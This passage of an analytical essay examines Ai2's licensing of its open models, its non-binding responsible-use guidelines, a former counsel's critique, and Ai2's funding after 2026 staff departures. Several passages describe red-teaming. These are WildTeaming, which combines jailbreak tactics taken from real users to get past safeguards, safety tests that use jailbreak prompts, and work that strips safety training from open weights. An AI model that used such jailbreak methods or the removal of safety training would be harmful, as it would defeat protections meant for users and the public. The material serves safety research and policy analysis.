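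The guidelines have less legal force than the ImpACT licence had. If a police department had used a model under that licence to predict which benefit claimants would commit fraud, it would have been in breach, and Ai2 could have demanded that it stop, ended its licence and named it publicly. If the department downloaded OLMo today, the Apache licence would not prohibit the same project. Even if the guidelines condemned it, Ai2 could not enforce them without showing that the department had agreed to follow them.

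### OlmoEarth still has restrictions

Ai2 kept binding restrictions in some cases. In November 2025 it released OlmoEarth, a family of models that analyse satellite images. Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) presents the family as open. The card for the smallest version, Ai2's *OlmoEarth v1 Nano*, lists a separate OlmoEarth Artifact License and says the model is intended for use in line with the guidelines. It omits the phrase about research and education that appears on the OLMo cards.

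Guerrero, an executive at the data-tools company Voxel51, writes that the licence bars use by the military and by extractive industries, such as mining and oil. This brief description in a company blog post leaves unclear how the licence defines either field and what happens after a breach. If it is accurate, the ban on extractive industries is new, since neither the tulu-7b licence nor Exhibit A mentions them. The military ban also sounds broader than the one in Exhibit A, which covers weapons and surveillance.

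Ai2 may have judged that satellite analysis carries particular risks, because a model that maps forests could also help to find troops or mineral deposits. That reasoning would be close to ImpACT's, which based licence terms on possible harm. The 2023 ImpACT licences left code under ordinary permissive terms, but the OlmoEarth licence covers the code too, according to the software listing *A library for developing earth system foundation models*. A mining company therefore could not avoid the restriction by using Ai2's code to train its own model from scratch.

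## Why does Ai2 combine open release with guidelines, and does the case hold?

Ai2 defends open release mainly by arguing that good science requires it. The argument is strong for giving researchers full access to OLMo and its training data, but weaker for letting everyone else use the model without restriction. The guidelines let Ai2 object to a use without forbidding it, which avoids restricting research but won't stop anyone who means harm.

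### The scientific argument

Ai2 argues that scientists need more than a finished model to understand why it behaves as it does. When a model answers a chemistry question correctly, for example, it may have worked the answer out, or the answer may have been in its training text. A researcher who can search that text can check. Ai2 restated the argument on 30 November 2026, reporting that outsiders had used its open releases to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. The same day it released Olmicro, a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They share a design and a training recipe, so researchers can compare them at different sizes. Researchers can also restart training from a saved checkpoint with one thing changed.

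Even Atkinson (2025), a severe critic, accepts much of this. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* uses Ai2 as the main example in its attack on special treatment for open-source AI. Atkinson was in-house counsel at Ai2 from June 2023 to January 2025. He grants that open models make experiments easier to control and repeat, and help researchers study a model's inner workings. He also reports that OLMo is fully open on 13 of the 14 criteria in a European index and partly open on the other, compared with three fully open for Meta's Llama 4.

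Ai2's second reason is that nobody yet knows how to make a capable model reliably safe, so outsiders should be able to work on the problem too. In its research principles, Ai2 rejects any simple division between safe and unsafe systems. It lists open questions such as what causes harmful behaviour and how to make a model unlearn it.

The safety tools Ai2 released in June 2024 are its best example. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) describes WildTeaming, a program that attacks models to find their weaknesses. It disguises harmful requests by combining tactics sampled from a set of 105,000 that real users devised to get past safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. The program found up to 4.5 times as many distinct successful attacks as earlier methods. Ai2 used the results to build 262,000 training examples, and models trained on them became harder to jailbreak with little loss of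 general ability.

The toolkit also includes WildGuard, the classifier with the access form. It detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Detecting refusals matters because a model can mistakenly refuse a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Dziri reports that WildGuard matched GPT-4 across the three tasks and beat it by up to 4.8% at detecting disguised harmful prompts. Ai2 trained and tested WildGuard on 92,000 labelled examples covering 13 kinds of risk, and released those as well.

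Finally, permissive terms let outsiders do this work without asking permission. By contrast, Atkinson points out that Meta's use policy for Llama 4 forbids circumventing the model's safety measures, with no exception for research. A university team that ran WildTeaming's attacks on Llama 4 to test its safeguards might break that policy. OLMo's Apache 2.0 license has no such clause, so the same team could attack OLMo freely.

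### Does the argument justify access for everyone?

None of this explains why a debt collector or a weapons company should have the same rights as a university. Atkinson suspects that few researchers would give up a good model because its licence ruled out military or commercial use. He also thinks a purely permissive licence signals "complete indifference" to how people use the technology.

The feedback that led Ai2 to relax Dolma's licence is some evidence against him. But Ai2 could have dropped the paperwork and the limits on sharing while keeping the ban on weapons. Ai2 also weakens its own case by asking people to promise research use on an access form before they download WildGuard. It evidently doesn't think such a promise makes research impossible.

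Ai2's better answer is that openness "reduces a growing concentration of power". The Ai2 engineer Dirk Groeneveld gave this reason in a reply that Atkinson quotes from TechCrunch. He accepted that people may misuse open models, but thought the benefits outweighed the harms, partly because of this effect on power. The reason extends beyond universities, because a small company that can build on OLMo depends less on OpenAI or Google. A licence for researchers only would not reduce that dependence.

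Atkinson doubts that open models have weakened the large companies at all. Computing costs are a reason to agree with him, since people who use free weights still have to pay for machines to run them. He would give special legal protection only to nonprofits whose main purpose is research, and only if they released their work for non-commercial use, required others to share on the same terms and restricted access to verified researchers. Ai2 is a nonprofit, but OLMo meets none of the three release conditions, and following the guidelines would not change that.

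Atkinson's plan has a drawback too. Someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and his draft conditions favour people attached to a nonprofit. A retired engineer or a journalist testing OLMo for bias might not qualify. The choice therefore depends on how much useful work such people do, which neither Ai2 nor Atkinson has measured.

### What the guidelines add

Guidelines suit Ai2's position because they let it say which uses it considers irresponsible without narrowing the licence. They also partly answer the charge of indifference, because they show that Ai2 cares how users behave, even if it has given up the power to make them comply.

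The guidelines are most likely to influence readers who already want to behave well. A university ethics board reviewing a study that uses OLMo can ask the researchers how their plan fits the guidelines, and a hospital's lawyers can use them to question a supplier, both without going to court. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which Ai2 staff helped write, gives developers longer guidance on diagnosing and reducing possible harms.

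The guidelines are binding for users of Ai2's hosted services, where accounts make them easier to enforce. Ai2 can require an account, makes its holder responsible for everything that happens under it, and forbids sharing the login or access key. If someone uses an account to write threats, Ai2 can suspend it.

### Would a binding licence stop malicious users?

A fraudster who has downloaded the weights will ignore the guidelines, and Ai2's approach does nothing to prevent that. But someone already breaking the criminal law is unlikely to obey a licence either.

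Supporters of use restrictions make a more modest claim. The RAIL Initiative's *RAIL license generator frontend*, a tool for writing Responsible AI Licenses, describes the clauses as a way to reduce the risk of misuse while still allowing free use and redistribution. McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700 repositories under licences of this kind in January 2024, but this measure of adoption doesn't show whether users obeyed the clauses.

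Ai2's terms may not reach or bind everyone who later uses the models. Atkinson cites a 2023 audit of licences on popular dataset sites by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of academic researchers. It found that more than 70% of the licences were missing and that error rates exceeded 50%. The audit covered datasets, not models, but users can hardly follow a restriction they aren't shown. Atkinson also argues that if copyright doesn't cover model weights, a developer cannot bind anyone beyond the first download.

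This creates a problem for his own position, because he criticises Ai2 for abandoning ImpACT-style restrictions yet thinks licences for models may be almost impossible to enforce. His proposal to verify researchers before they download anything is more consistent, because it relies on controlling access. It would keep out casual misusers, but a single verified researcher could undo it by reposting the files, and Ai2 couldn't recall the copies.

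A binding clause would make the most difference to a law-abiding organisation with a harmful but legal plan. A company that sells software for tracking protesters, for example, has lawyers, investors and a reputation to protect, so a clear prohibition might lead it to choose another model even if Ai2 never sued. A guideline gives it much less reason to avoid OLMo. Ai2 gave up its influence over such companies when it chose Apache 2.0 for OLMo, and its arguments about science do not explain why that was worth it.

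Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, said in 2023 that people do bad things with every powerful technology and that openness is the best way to understand and manage the risks. Atkinson quotes these remarks from the New York Times and replies that attackers can also learn from the research that openness makes possible. A paper explaining why a safeguard fails helps both the person repairing it and the person trying to get around it, and the attacker needs to succeed only occasionally.

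How much this matters depends on what an attacker gains from Ai2's release that they couldn't get elsewhere. Atkinson dismisses such comparisons as an excuse, like a chemical company pointing out that others have already polluted the river. The analogy is weak because more chemicals make the river dirtier, while a second-best model may add nothing for a criminal who can download a better one. Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's later training until 2026, concedes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the models were far from the frontier, even for their size. This objection is weaker for Molmo 3, which by Ai2's own figures beats a leading closed model in most areas of visual ability.

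### Does the wording put off lawful businesses?

The phrase "research and educational use" may deter businesses, even though Apache 2.0 permits commercial use. For example, a company that makes scheduling software for dentists might be choosing between OLMo and another model of similar quality. Both are licensed under Apache 2.0, but only OLMo's card adds that the model is intended for research and educational use. The company's lawyer may conclude that this statement isn't binding and still recommend the other model to avoid the question.

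Ai2 could remove the doubt, without changing anyone's rights, by adding a sentence to the card saying that the licence also permits commercial use. The omission also works against Ai2's argument about power, since small companies without a legal department are most likely to be put off. There is no count of businesses that have rejected OLMo for this reason, so the effect could be small.

### Are the guidelines a substitute for technical safeguards?

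Ai2 has done more than publish responsible-use rules, which a developer could use as a cheaper substitute for making a model safe. Its December 2025 technical report on Olmo 3 compares the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before answering, with several competitors on a set of safety tests.

Some of the tests consist of harmful requests, either plain or hidden inside a jailbreak. For one test, Ai2 sampled 300 prompts that pair harmful instructions with various jailbreaks. WildGuard then classifies the output as safe or unsafe. XSTest checks whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from similar-looking harmless ones, and BBQ tests for social bias.

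A model's good behaviour under ordinary questioning is poor evidence of how it will respond to someone determined to jailbreak it. Olmo and its competitors score between 78.1 and 93.9 on XSTest, and between 75.9 and 90.7 on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. On DoAnythingNow, which uses jailbreaks, their scores range from 15.6 to 100. The model that scored 15.6 still scored 69.7 on HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests.

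Ai2 scores these tests with its own classifier, WildGuard, so any consistent errors in WildGuard would affect the results. It uses the same classifier to score competitors' models, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the errors. Ai2 also published the classifier and its training data, so outsiders can look for such errors.

The scores are for the model as Ai2 released it. Anyone with the weights can train it further, and Atkinson cites work from 2024 that removed Llama 3's safety training in minutes. Companies that run closed models can at least add a new filter for every user. Ai2 can do so on its own site but not for copies of OLMo that people run on their own computers, and a user who never downloads the next version will keep the old model's faults.

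Responsible businesses therefore have to add their own protection. WildGuard would be a natural choice, since Dziri reports that as a filter it outperformed comparable open tools at blocking harmful prompts without refusing harmless ones. But its access form requires a promise of research use, which hinders businesses that want the filter for safety. Ai2 could fix this by rewriting one checkbox.

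### Can Ai2 keep its side of the bargain?

Ai2's argument assumes that someone will keep paying for fully open models good enough to be worth studying. That funding looked secure at the end of 2025. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia had awarded Ai2 $152 million to build open models for science, and Ai2 (2025) summed up its year in a newsletter under the principle "openness first".

Farhadi's departure in March 2026 raised doubts about whether Ai2 would keep building open foundation models. GeekWire reported that he wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, and that the board chair, Bill Hilf, called the cost of doing so with open models "extraordinary" for a nonprofit. Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo. People told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder was replacing general annual support with funding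 for individual proposals, and would probably favour practical applications over open foundation models. The funder said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that it was still developing its own strategy.

Ai2 has continued to release open models and tools since then. Its news page for autumn 2026 lists new software for training large models and an 8-billion-parameter model that writes scientific reports with citations, and the releases of late November and December followed. Much of this work is smaller or more specialised than Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. Small models can still support the scientific case for open release because they are cheaper to experiment on, which is the purpose of Olmicro. The case would be weaker if large models fail in ways that small ones don't.

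Lambert still believed in Ai2's mission when he left in June 2026. He wrote in Interconnects that Ai2's best work is research infrastructure, and he described meeting graduate students who were building on Olmo. But he judged that fully open recipes for post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, were about as far behind the leading companies as they had ever been, and that the gap was growing. Developers do most of their safety training at that stage, so if the gap keeps growing, outsiders will be studying safety methods that the most capable models no longer use.
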